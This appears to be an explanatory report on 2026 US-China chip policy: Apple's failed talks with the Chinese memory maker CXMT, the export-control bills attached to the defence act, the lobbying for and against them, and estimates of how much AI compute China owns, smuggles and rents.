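Apple had good reason to want its guarantee even though buying was legal. Apple is still allowed to buy standard chips from YMTC, which is already listed, although The Next Web describes a listing as the step that would turn the administration's objections into a rule. Listing CXMT would hurt Apple more indirectly, because American companies would need a licence to send CXMT any controlled tools, spare parts or software. CXMT might then struggle to keep its factories running, and Apple could lose a supplier after months of testing.

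From December 2027, US federal agencies may not buy products, including finished devices, that contain CXMT or YMTC chips. A company that sells laptops to the government will have to keep those chips out of the models it sells them and be able to prove it.

### Micron, Congress and Lutnick

Micron asked the administration not to let Apple use Chinese memory, arguing that it would damage US production. Micron plans to spend $250 billion on projects in New York, Idaho and Virginia. Hess (2026) writes in *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* that the dispute could make President Trump choose between lower prices and domestic chip production.

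Lawmakers sent three letters in July. The first went to Lutnick on 14 July from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), they argued that every purchase would directly subsidise the Chinese army's development of memory technology. They asked BIS to speed up a review of whether to put CXMT on the Entity List. They also wanted to ban Americans from buying CXMT and YMTC memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure, though this would not have covered an iPhone sold in Shanghai.

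Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), blamed the administration instead. He wrote to Lutnick on 22 July that the Commerce Department appeared to have held back subsidies promised to Samsung and SK hynix for American factories, making the shortage worse and pushing device makers towards CXMT. But those subsidies would have done little for laptops in 2026, because SK hynix's were for a plant that makes memory for AI and Samsung's were for logic chips.

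A week later seven senators, led by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Chuck Schumer, wrote to Cook asking Apple to promise by 21 August that it would not use CXMT or YMTC memory in any product, including those sold only in China (Senator Schumer's office, 2026). They argued that the China-only limit would not last, because once a chip has passed Apple's tests, using it worldwide is "a single procurement decision away". They also asked what technical information Apple had given CXMT. Four of the seven represent New York, Idaho or Indiana, where Micron or SK hynix is building plants, so they also have a local interest.

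Lutnick told the Wall Street Journal on 14 August that the administration was "not in favor" of Apple buying Chinese memory, and that he had told the company so "plainly". No one announced a rule to prevent it.

### What HP, Acer and Asus did

HP, Acer and Asus moved faster and more quietly than Apple. They finished testing CXMT's DRAM around the middle of 2026 and began shipping it in a few laptop models sold only outside the United States. This avoided American politics and the coming federal ban.

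Volumes were small, apparently more because buyers depended on the large memory makers than because of Washington. An executive at one computer company told Nikkei Asia that "we dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment", according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply about nine-tenths of the world's DRAM, and in a shortage they decide who gets it. A company that moved a large order to CXMT could get lower priority for the rest of its memory.

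Buying from CXMT gave these device makers a supplier they had already tested, which is useful because testing a new one takes months. CXMT did not offer them a discount, and they could not book chips beyond the current quarter.

### Why the talks with Apple stalled

Apple had wanted to pay less than its existing suppliers charged. In early August, a week before Lutnick's interview, *中 CXMT, 애플 가격 인하 요구 거부…삼성·SK하이닉스 반사이익 되나* (Kwon, 2026) cited Chinese reports that the talks had collapsed because CXMT insisted on charging about as much as Samsung and SK hynix. TechNode's *Apple’s Talks with China’s CXMT Hit a Price Hurdle* (2026) described the dispute in milder terms, and the Wall Street Journal still reported a few days later that Apple was exploring a purchase.

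Kwon also quotes a Morningstar analyst, who says CXMT has less room to cut prices because it needs about 30% more wafers than its rivals for the same output. That cannot have been the main obstacle, since CXMT kept about 85% of its revenue after production costs in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware. It could easily have afforded a 10% discount but had no reason to give one, because Chinese customers would pay the full price.

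In late October several outlets reported that CXMT had turned Apple down. Gerke's *Speicherhersteller CXMT lehnt ausländische Kunden ab* adds that a Taiwanese server maker also failed to get memory, and that whether the Chinese government influenced CXMT's decision is unknown. Neither Apple nor CXMT had confirmed the refusal, according to Báo Mới's *Apple bị công ty chip Trung Quốc từ chối*, and these reports may describe the talks that failed in August.

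John Ternus, who succeeded Cook on 1 September, called the memory chip shortage a "serious crisis" and said Apple was exploring every way to secure parts (Kitson, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus calls shortage of memory chips a “serious crisis”*). In September Apple raised the price of the iPhone 17 by $100, at a time of year when it usually cuts the price of older models.

Apple also committed more money to its suppliers, raising its manufacturing purchase obligations by $33 billion in one quarter to $89.7 billion, according to CNA's *Apple shares slide as Ternus sounds alarm on memory costs*. Apple has not disclosed how much of that is for memory. IBTimes UK's *Apple CEO Calls Memory Pricing Unprecedented* reports that Khan still expected memory shortages to limit sales of Macs and iPads in the last quarter of the year.

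### How much relief could CXMT give?

In the short term, CXMT could have sold Apple more chips, but probably not cheaper ones. Mint reports that CXMT's prices matched and sometimes exceeded those of Micron, SK hynix and Samsung, and that it had already committed its whole capacity for 2026. Selling memory to Apple would therefore have meant selling less to another customer, most likely a Chinese company, which would have had to look elsewhere, perhaps to Samsung. Apple would have been better off, but the total supply of memory would not have increased.

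ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* makes the best case for allowing the purchases. It argues that the US should accept CXMT memory in products made for the Chinese market, and that this would lower prices for American companies and consumers too. Prices could fall even if no CXMT chips reached the United States, because each one in an iPhone sold in Shanghai would free a Samsung chip for an iPhone sold in Chicago. But prices would fall only if Apple's orders led CXMT to produce more memory, and CXMT already has plenty of cash and is building factories as fast as it can get tools for them.

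Even CXMT's planned growth is small compared with the shortage. The company reportedly expects to add about 100,000 wafers a month within a year, which is about 3% of the roughly 3.3 million a month that Morgan Stanley's forecast implies for the world in 2028. Because CXMT needs about 30% more wafers than its rivals for the same output, this would add only about 2% to the world's memory.

Apple may have wanted to buy from CXMT partly to get better terms from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. A buyer can use a fourth supplier this way even if it orders little from that supplier, but only if the supplier has chips to sell. Kwon reports that some in the industry think the failed talks strengthened the other three companies' position.

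Other companies may need the relief more than Apple. Apple expects to keep 45% to 46% of its revenue after production costs in the last quarter of 2026, down from 47.9% the quarter before. Makers of cheap phones and laptops keep a much smaller share. Khanna's letter cites a forecast that 22% fewer phone models under $400 will be on the market through 2027.

### How much would Apple's orders help CXMT?

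CXMT's revenue was $17.8 billion in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times, or about $71 billion a year at that rate. Its contracts with Chinese companies give some idea of what an Apple deal might have been worth. Kwon puts Tencent's contract at $3 billion, and ByteDance's at up to $7 billion over as many as five years. An Apple contract the size of ByteDance's would bring in about $1.4 billion a year, or 2% of CXMT's revenue.

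A much larger deal would still be a small part of CXMT's business. Suppose Apple sells 45 million iPhones a year in China, each with 12 gigabytes of memory, and buys all that memory from CXMT at the average world price of $1.90 per gigabit. That comes to about $182 a phone and $8.2 billion a year, less than 12% of CXMT's revenue. While the shortage lasts, the deal would add little to that revenue, because CXMT can sell the same chips to someone else for the same price.

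The claim that Apple's purchases would finance China's army is therefore weak for now, and CXMT's link to the military is in dispute. CXMT sued the Pentagon in late August to get off the 1260H list. According to ChinaTechNews' *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), the case will test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough to justify the label. The senators note that state-owned shareholders held more than 35% of CXMT before its July stock market listing, but they give no example of CXMT supplying the military.

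The transfer of know-how is a more serious concern. Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer who writes in a personal capacity and acknowledges that his employer would benefit from cheaper memory, points to Apple's history in China. By 2015 Apple was putting $55 billion a year into its Chinese suppliers, and it says it has trained 28 million people there. The licence requirement would stop Apple from sending CXMT its designs, but Apple could still teach CXMT by rejecting bad chips. CXMT already has demanding customers in China, though, so it can learn this way without Apple.

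Opponents have a better argument about the years after the shortage. The senators warn that CXMT's chips sometimes cost more than its rivals', but also that subsidised Chinese producers drive prices below market levels. The higher prices describe 2026, while below-market prices could come in 2028, when CXMT's new factories are running and Micron's American plants need customers. If Apple has approved CXMT's chips by then, it can switch suppliers much faster, and other companies may take its approval as a sign of quality.

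Refusing to buy may not stop Chinese memory makers from growing. Apple considered using YMTC's NAND in the iPhone in 2022 but dropped the idea after members of Congress criticized it. YMTC became the world's third-largest NAND supplier without Apple, mostly by selling to Chinese customers.

Moolenaar and Whitesides also warned that American companies that depend on Chinese memory could start lobbying for looser controls on the tools that Chinese factories need. HP, Acer and Asus buy too little of it to have much reason to lobby. But Apple asked the Commerce Department not to restrict CXMT before agreeing to buy any of its chips.

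## Who pushes for and against new laws in Congress?

In early December 2026, three bills on AI chips and chipmaking tools were close to becoming law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and give Congress a role in licensing weaker ones. The Chip Security Act would require companies to be able to verify where their exported chips are. The MATCH Act would press US allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict chipmaking tools as tightly as the United States does. Lawmakers from both parties support the bills, while Nvidia, AMD and some of President Trump's allies have tried to stop or weaken them.

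Supporters have attached all three to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets military policy and spending limits. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so lawmakers add bills to it that might never get a vote of their own. This year's drafts also cover shoplifting gangs and the Export-Import Bank, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

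Attaching a chip bill to the NDAA also protects it from a veto. Trump could easily reject a separate bill that limits his power over exports, but he wants the military spending in the defence act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, therefore expects Trump to have to sign almost anything in it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

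### The GAIN AI Act of 2025

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). It would have given American customers a right of first refusal on chips before a chipmaker could get a licence to sell them to China. It would also have made it US policy to refuse export licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to hold back exports of weaker chips while Americans were waiting for them.

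Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding the buyers-first requirement to the defence bill on 4 September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The Senate passed the bill, including the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October. The House version contained nothing similar, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the act.

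Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues against the GAIN AI Act in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. He calls the Act protectionist because it would have rationed even chips the government considered safe to sell to China. He also argues that the shortage it was meant to address did not exist, citing White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

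That forecast now looks wrong. In a chip shortage like the one in 2026, the GAIN AI Act would have worked almost like a ban on sales to China, because some American company would always have been waiting to buy the chips. That gave Nvidia good reason to fight the bill, and Microsoft and Amazon good reason to support it.

Nvidia led the lobbying against the Act with the White House's support, and Congress left the Act out of the final defence bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that this happened after Jensen Huang met Trump. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the Act.

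Sen. Jim Banks got part of what he wanted in the January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. His office says the rule adopted the Act's core principles. But BIS can rewrite a rule whenever the administration wants, as companies saw when it banned the H20 and allowed it again within months. Banks's next bill would put limits into law, so that only Congress could remove them.

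### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in April with two more senators from each party.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data-centre chips into two groups. It bans the sale of "restricted" chips to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other arms-embargoed country that the Secretary of State adds. "Covered" chips need a licence, and BIS must explain each licence to Congress before granting it. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The bill sets much lower limits for chips first marketed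 after 1 January 2026.

| Data-centre chip | TPP | Treatment for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,370 | Licence with notice to Congress, because of its fast memory |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Licence with notice to Congress |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | Licence with notice to Congress |
| A new chip marketed in 2027 | 18,000 | Ban, because of its date |
| Blackwell | 36,000 to 40,000 | Ban |

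The date rule stops Nvidia from designing more chips to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20. It also means the group of chips China may buy can only get older. Nvidia has already moved production away from the H200, and any successor would have to stay under the lower limits. Within a few years there might be little left to license.

BIS would have to send the application and proposed licence for a covered chip to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approval, or 60 days in summer. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance, "directly or indirectly". A second certificate would have to state that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips, or of parts such as HBM, for Americans.

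Those certificates would be hard to sign honestly, because some H200 buyers BIS approved are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, and every H200 uses HBM that could have gone into chips for American customers. If officials applied the text strictly, they could approve hardly any H200s while the shortage lasts.

The House bill would give Congress only a weak check on an administration that approved a chip sale over its objections. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the bill copies the law on arms sales, under which Congress can pass a joint resolution to block a deal. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Lawmakers have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale.

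Khawam thinks the informal part of the arms-sales system matters more. The State Department shows planned sales to the committees in advance and generally does not go ahead if a committee's chair or senior opposition member objects. The chip bill would not create this custom for chips, but committee leaders could try to establish it. From January 2027 Democrats will control both committees, and Warren is the senior Democrat on one of them. The bill's notices would also show lawmakers who is buying. BIS approved exports of nearly 880,000 chips to China before Mast published the records, and under the bill his committee would have seen each application beforehand.

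The Senate bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration gives Congress a national AI strategy. Officials would have to judge in that strategy whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. David Sacks's argument for selling the H200 rests mainly on his answer to that question, and the government has so far acted on his answer without publishing an analysis.

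Another clause would help cloud companies by letting "trusted" American companies move chips without a licence to their own data centres in countries outside the embargoed group, as long as they keep control of the chips. This would allow Mast and Banks to offer Microsoft, Amazon and Google easier exports to those countries in a bill that limits Nvidia's sales to China.

### Is the Blackwell ban permanent or does it last 18 months?

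Press accounts differ on how long the ban would last. In July, congressional reporters wrote that the Senate's new text shortened it from two years to 18 months; Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) republished their article as *Tech*. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described the updated ban as permanent, but three days later Eastland reported that it would last "at least 18 months". Congress had not published the final text by then.

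The April text suggests how all three could be right. It gives the ban no end date but lets BIS change the definition of a restricted chip 24 months after the administration submits the AI strategy. BIS could then raise the TPP limit above Blackwell's score, and the ban would no longer cover Blackwell. If negotiators shortened this waiting period to 18 months, one reporter could call the ban permanent and another could say it lasts at least 18 months.

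The six-month difference could decide which president gets to loosen the ban. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so with a 24-month wait his officials could change the limits themselves only if they submitted the strategy by 20 January 2027, just weeks after Congress passed the act. With an 18-month wait, they would have until July 2027. They would also have a reason to hurry, because H200 licences stay frozen until they submit the strategy. Under the April text, a majority of an interagency committee must approve any change, and the change must not harm national security. If negotiators instead wrote in an expiry date, the ban would end without any such decision.

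### Tracking chips and closing the rental gap

The Chip Security Act advanced most easily, passing the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. In June, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga offered a version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that starts with an official assessment of available ways to verify where chips are.

That partly answers the Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint, which former congressman Todd Tiahrt quotes in Townhall, that the technology is untested. Eastland also reports that the final version would accept inventory monitoring instead of location tracking. Nvidia has just begun requiring cloud companies abroad to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so it would then have a good chance of complying with the law using its own product.

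The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, would extend export control law to the use of controlled chips over a network, which includes renting them. Supporters have written similar limits into the AI OVERWATCH Act at the urging of Dave McCormick, a Republican senator. A law would remove the doubt about BIS's authority to issue its November 2026 rule on renting. It might also go further than that rule, which still lets Chinese companies rent smaller amounts of computing power without a licence. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised bill bans remote access to the most advanced chips.

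### The MATCH Act and the toolmakers

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) drew the most opposition of the three in committee, which passed it 36 to 8 in April. It concerns the machines Chinese companies need to make their own chips. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials already work under strict US rules. When those rules stop an American sale, a Chinese factory may still be able to buy a comparable machine from Tokyo Electron in Japan, or have ASML in the Netherlands service the machines it already has.

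Under the bill, US officials would first negotiate with allied governments to align their controls. After the negotiating period, the administration would have to directly apply American controls to the foreign companies. Washington can try this because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego.

ASML expects about 20% of its revenue to come from China this year, while Nvidia's H200 sales to China were about 2% of its revenue in the quarter to October. The bill would not end all of ASML's Chinese sales, so the direct loss would be less than 20% of revenue, but ASML still has more at stake than Nvidia. ASML already cannot sell its EUV machines to China, so its remaining sales there are mostly of older equipment, the kind that the Chinese memory maker CXMT uses.

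Toolmakers won one concession. An earlier version would have banned their staff from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban would have gradually put them out of use. The revised text instead requires companies to get US permission for this work, Eastland reports. BIS would decide on the requests and could refuse or grant all of them.

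American toolmakers would gain if Tokyo Electron and ASML had to give up the same Chinese customers, since those rivals now profit from restrictions that bind only American companies. The toolmakers would lose if Congress also restricted tools they can still sell. Micron would probably benefit from either change, because its Chinese competitors in memory chips, CXMT and YMTC, need foreign tools to expand.

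The Dutch and Japanese governments object as much to losing control over their export decisions as to losing trade. They issue their own export licences, and the bill would have Washington overrule them if talks failed. The bill may still strengthen the American side in those talks, because negotiators could truthfully say that Congress has left them no choice. But the allies may come to see cooperation as pointless, and the United States still depends on them to police shipments and share information.

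Beijing denounced the plan to put the bills into the defence act, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How the two sides have lobbied

Many of the bills' most vocal supporters are conservatives. In an August letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), the foundation, American Compass and Heritage Action urged House Republican leaders to keep all three bills in the defence act. Warren's reasons are more about industry. In a May release from Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026), she warned that China copies American technology and then "puts us out of business". Huang gives a similar fear of a Chinese rival as his reason for wanting to sell to China.

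Days before the House committee voted in January, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the OVERWATCH Act within two days in very similar words. Khawam reports that two of them made the same typing error, writing "Al" with a small L for "AI". Several had ties to a public relations company that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Mast accused Huang of using "paid minions", but no one has shown who paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

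Sacks opposed the bill more openly. When someone on social media called it an assault on the president's authority, he replied "Correct." Khawam considers the constitutional objection weak, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade and presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power to them.

The ban on Blackwell chips is awkward to oppose because Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get them, so Banks and his allies present that part of the bill as writing Trump's policy into law. In September, Nvidia and AMD were still asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

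The table sets out the main positions. "Unstated" means that a group has not clearly taken a public side on that bill.

| Group | GAIN AI (2025) | AI OVERWATCH | Chip Security | MATCH | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and Warren | For (Banks) | For | For | For | Sen. Jim Banks's office; Eastland |
| White House | Against | Sacks against; Trump favours a Blackwell ban | Unstated | Unstated | Khawam; Eastland |
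| Nvidia | Against | Against | Doubted that tracking was feasible | Unstated | Eastland; Khawam |
| AMD | Unstated | Against | Unstated | Unstated | Mills |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Unstated | Unstated | Critical | Unstated | Townhall |
| Microsoft and Amazon | For | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic | Unstated | For | For | For | Amodei's November essay |
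| OpenAI | Unstated | For tighter chip limits in general | Unstated | For tighter tool limits in general | Bloomberg |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated, but would lose sales | Eastland |
| Conservative groups in the August letter | Unstated | For | For | For | Foundation for American Innovation |
| Chinese government | Unstated | Against | Against | Against | Chow |

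### The satellite precedent

In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress also used the defence act to class commercial communications satellites as munitions. That put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules that cover missiles and fighter jets. Khawam cites the law as evidence that Congress may take export decisions away from a president who wants looser controls. Tiahrt, who voted for the law, now cites it as a warning.

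European manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and selling them as "ITAR-free". Customers bought them to avoid American paperwork, and American companies lost business. Tiahrt points out that Congress took nearly 15 years to correct the law, even though the Defense and State departments had concluded by then that it was harming American industry and security. He expects chip buyers to turn away from American technology in the same way. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

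Supporters reply that Huawei cannot yet offer an equal product. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites an estimate by the former official Chris McGuire that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Europe's satellite makers, by contrast, could build competitive satellites once they had replaced the American components.

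The two laws also cover different customers. The 1998 law made satellites harder to sell everywhere, including to allies, and those allies bought ITAR-free satellites. The OVERWATCH Act's ban applies to China and a few other adversaries, and the Act makes it easier for trusted American companies to export to friendly countries. China was already trying to do without American chips, so the Act gives few new countries a reason to do the same. It could still help Huawei by reducing competition in China.

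Tiahrt's warning applies better to the MATCH Act. If Washington claims control over ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines because they contain American parts, both companies have a reason to buy those parts elsewhere. Replacing a part as specialised as a light source would take years, but European satellite makers also had years to replace their American parts.

His complaint about rigidity is also partly right. A limit such as a TPP of 21,000 will look low in a few years, and Congress rarely revises a law quickly. The OVERWATCH Act at least allows BIS to adjust the numbers after the waiting period, whereas changing the satellite rules took another act of Congress.

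### Where the defence act stands

The House passed its $1.15 trillion defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026). The Senate never voted on its own bill. Democrats blocked debate on 14 July because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost, and the Senate withdrew the motion to take it up nine days later (BillTrack50, 2026). Leaders of both chambers have since negotiated a joint text in private.

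The Megaspeed scandal made the chip measures easier to include. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip limits, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said new limits were very likely. On 3 December the negotiators still needed the consent of only one lawmaker, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He agreed to all three bills shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

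The main danger to the chip bills is now the dispute over funding the war with Iran. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some Democrats want the defence act or the government funding bill to cut off money for the war, and that key lawmakers fear the act could fail for the first time in decades. On 3 December, Thune began the procedure for a Senate vote on a package that would combine the defence act with money to keep the government open after 11 December, and said the text might come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Shortly before, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

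If the package fails and nothing replaces it, the bills expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which gives Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms now. Warren and her allies could reintroduce the bills with more votes behind them, but not enough to override a veto on their own. They would probably need another defence act, which would normally be due at the end of 2027.

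## What have the controls done so far?

Chinese companies own 5% to 10% of the world's AI computing power, depending on the source and method. Smugglers have brought several hundred thousand restricted chips into China, and Chinese developers rent perhaps a fifth of their computing power in other countries. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year. These are all estimates, some with very wide margins of error, because smuggling is hidden and cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. Most come from the Institute for Progress and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects AI data. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, expresses the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate of its own.

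These groups convert different chips into H100 equivalents so they can add them up. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The conversion ignores memory, networking and software. It probably overstates Huawei's computing power, since Huawei's software gets less out of each chip than Nvidia's does.

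### China's share of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that, at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share has been falling. The Chinese figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China but excludes smuggled chips.

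Epoch AI has also estimated where AI compute has gone using customs records and domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch's main estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock, which would raise the Chinese share from 5% to about 8%. Customs records can also include some of these chips, since trading them is legal inside China and importers there have less reason to hide them.

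The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and will have access to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's study. About 65% of the 2027 total would be chips designed in the United States.

Epoch's figures imply a much lower total, roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents inside China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The two totals are for different years, and the Institute for Progress also counts about a million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different assumptions about smuggling and Chinese production.

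### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Epoch is 90% confident that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If the highest figure is right, smuggling had brought China more AI compute than legal purchases and domestic production together.

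Epoch estimated the number in two ways. It first listed every publicly alleged case of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Super Micro prosecution and the Megaspeed case account for nearly 90% of that total. Neither case has been proved in court, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

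Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling journalists and investigators detect. It assumed between 10% and 80%, most likely about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The true total would be a quarter larger than the detected total if the share were 80%, and ten times as large if it were 10%.

Epoch made its other estimate from black-market sales in China. Following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, using what reporters had learned from brokers and sales contracts. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, with volumes ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the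 cases, and Epoch averaged the two, giving more weight to the cases. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears because several of the same deals are included in both estimates.

The table compares the main estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Source | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled by end of 2025 | H100 equivalents by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
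| ChinaTalk | Uses the figure above | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Some evidence supports Epoch's assumption. The Super Micro indictment describes Blackwell servers, and Chinese dealers told the Financial Times that the Blackwell B200 was the chip most in demand. CNAS (2025) quotes a Chinese start-up founder who thought in 2024 that the country already had more than 100,000 H100s.

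Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, but seldom by a factor of six.

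Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap.

Tighter rules also make smuggling more profitable. Dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in the three months after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, according to the Financial Times. By Epoch's count, China had by then legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of only about 220,000 H100s. Smugglers had supplied about three times as much computing power by the end of 2025.

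### How much compute do Chinese companies rent abroad?

The Institute for Progress forecasts that renting will supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews reports these amounts as 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2027.

ChinaTalk's estimates of how much of their compute Chinese companies rent have varied widely. In April it put the share at more than a third. On 16 November, the day the new rule on renting came out, its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put it at two-fifths. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published shortly afterwards, put it at about a fifth. The estimate halved because ChinaTalk used a new model of China's compute, not because companies were renting less.

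The new model also estimates how much of China's compute is suitable for training the most advanced AI models. Rented chips are usually in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up a third of this narrower category, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Losing rented clusters would therefore hurt Chinese developers who want to train a leading model more than the overall share suggests. DePue's finding that six recent Chinese models show traces of Blackwell chips also suggests that these developers rely on rented clusters, although smuggled Blackwells would leave the same traces.

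Both groups may be far off. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, tries only to set limits on the amount. It starts from Epoch's estimate that large American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022, then subtracts what American AI companies rent. That could leave anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million for Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk estimates are both near the bottom of that range. The providers' records could settle the matter, but nobody outside the companies has seen them.

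These estimates describe China before the November rule takes full effect in February 2027. ChinaTalk expects the rule to give the United States about six extra months if the Commerce Department enforces it, but considers enforcement uncertain. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so Chinese customers could switch from data centres in Malaysia to ones in Virginia.

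### What Huawei makes, in H100 equivalents

The market research company IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 in all of 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia.

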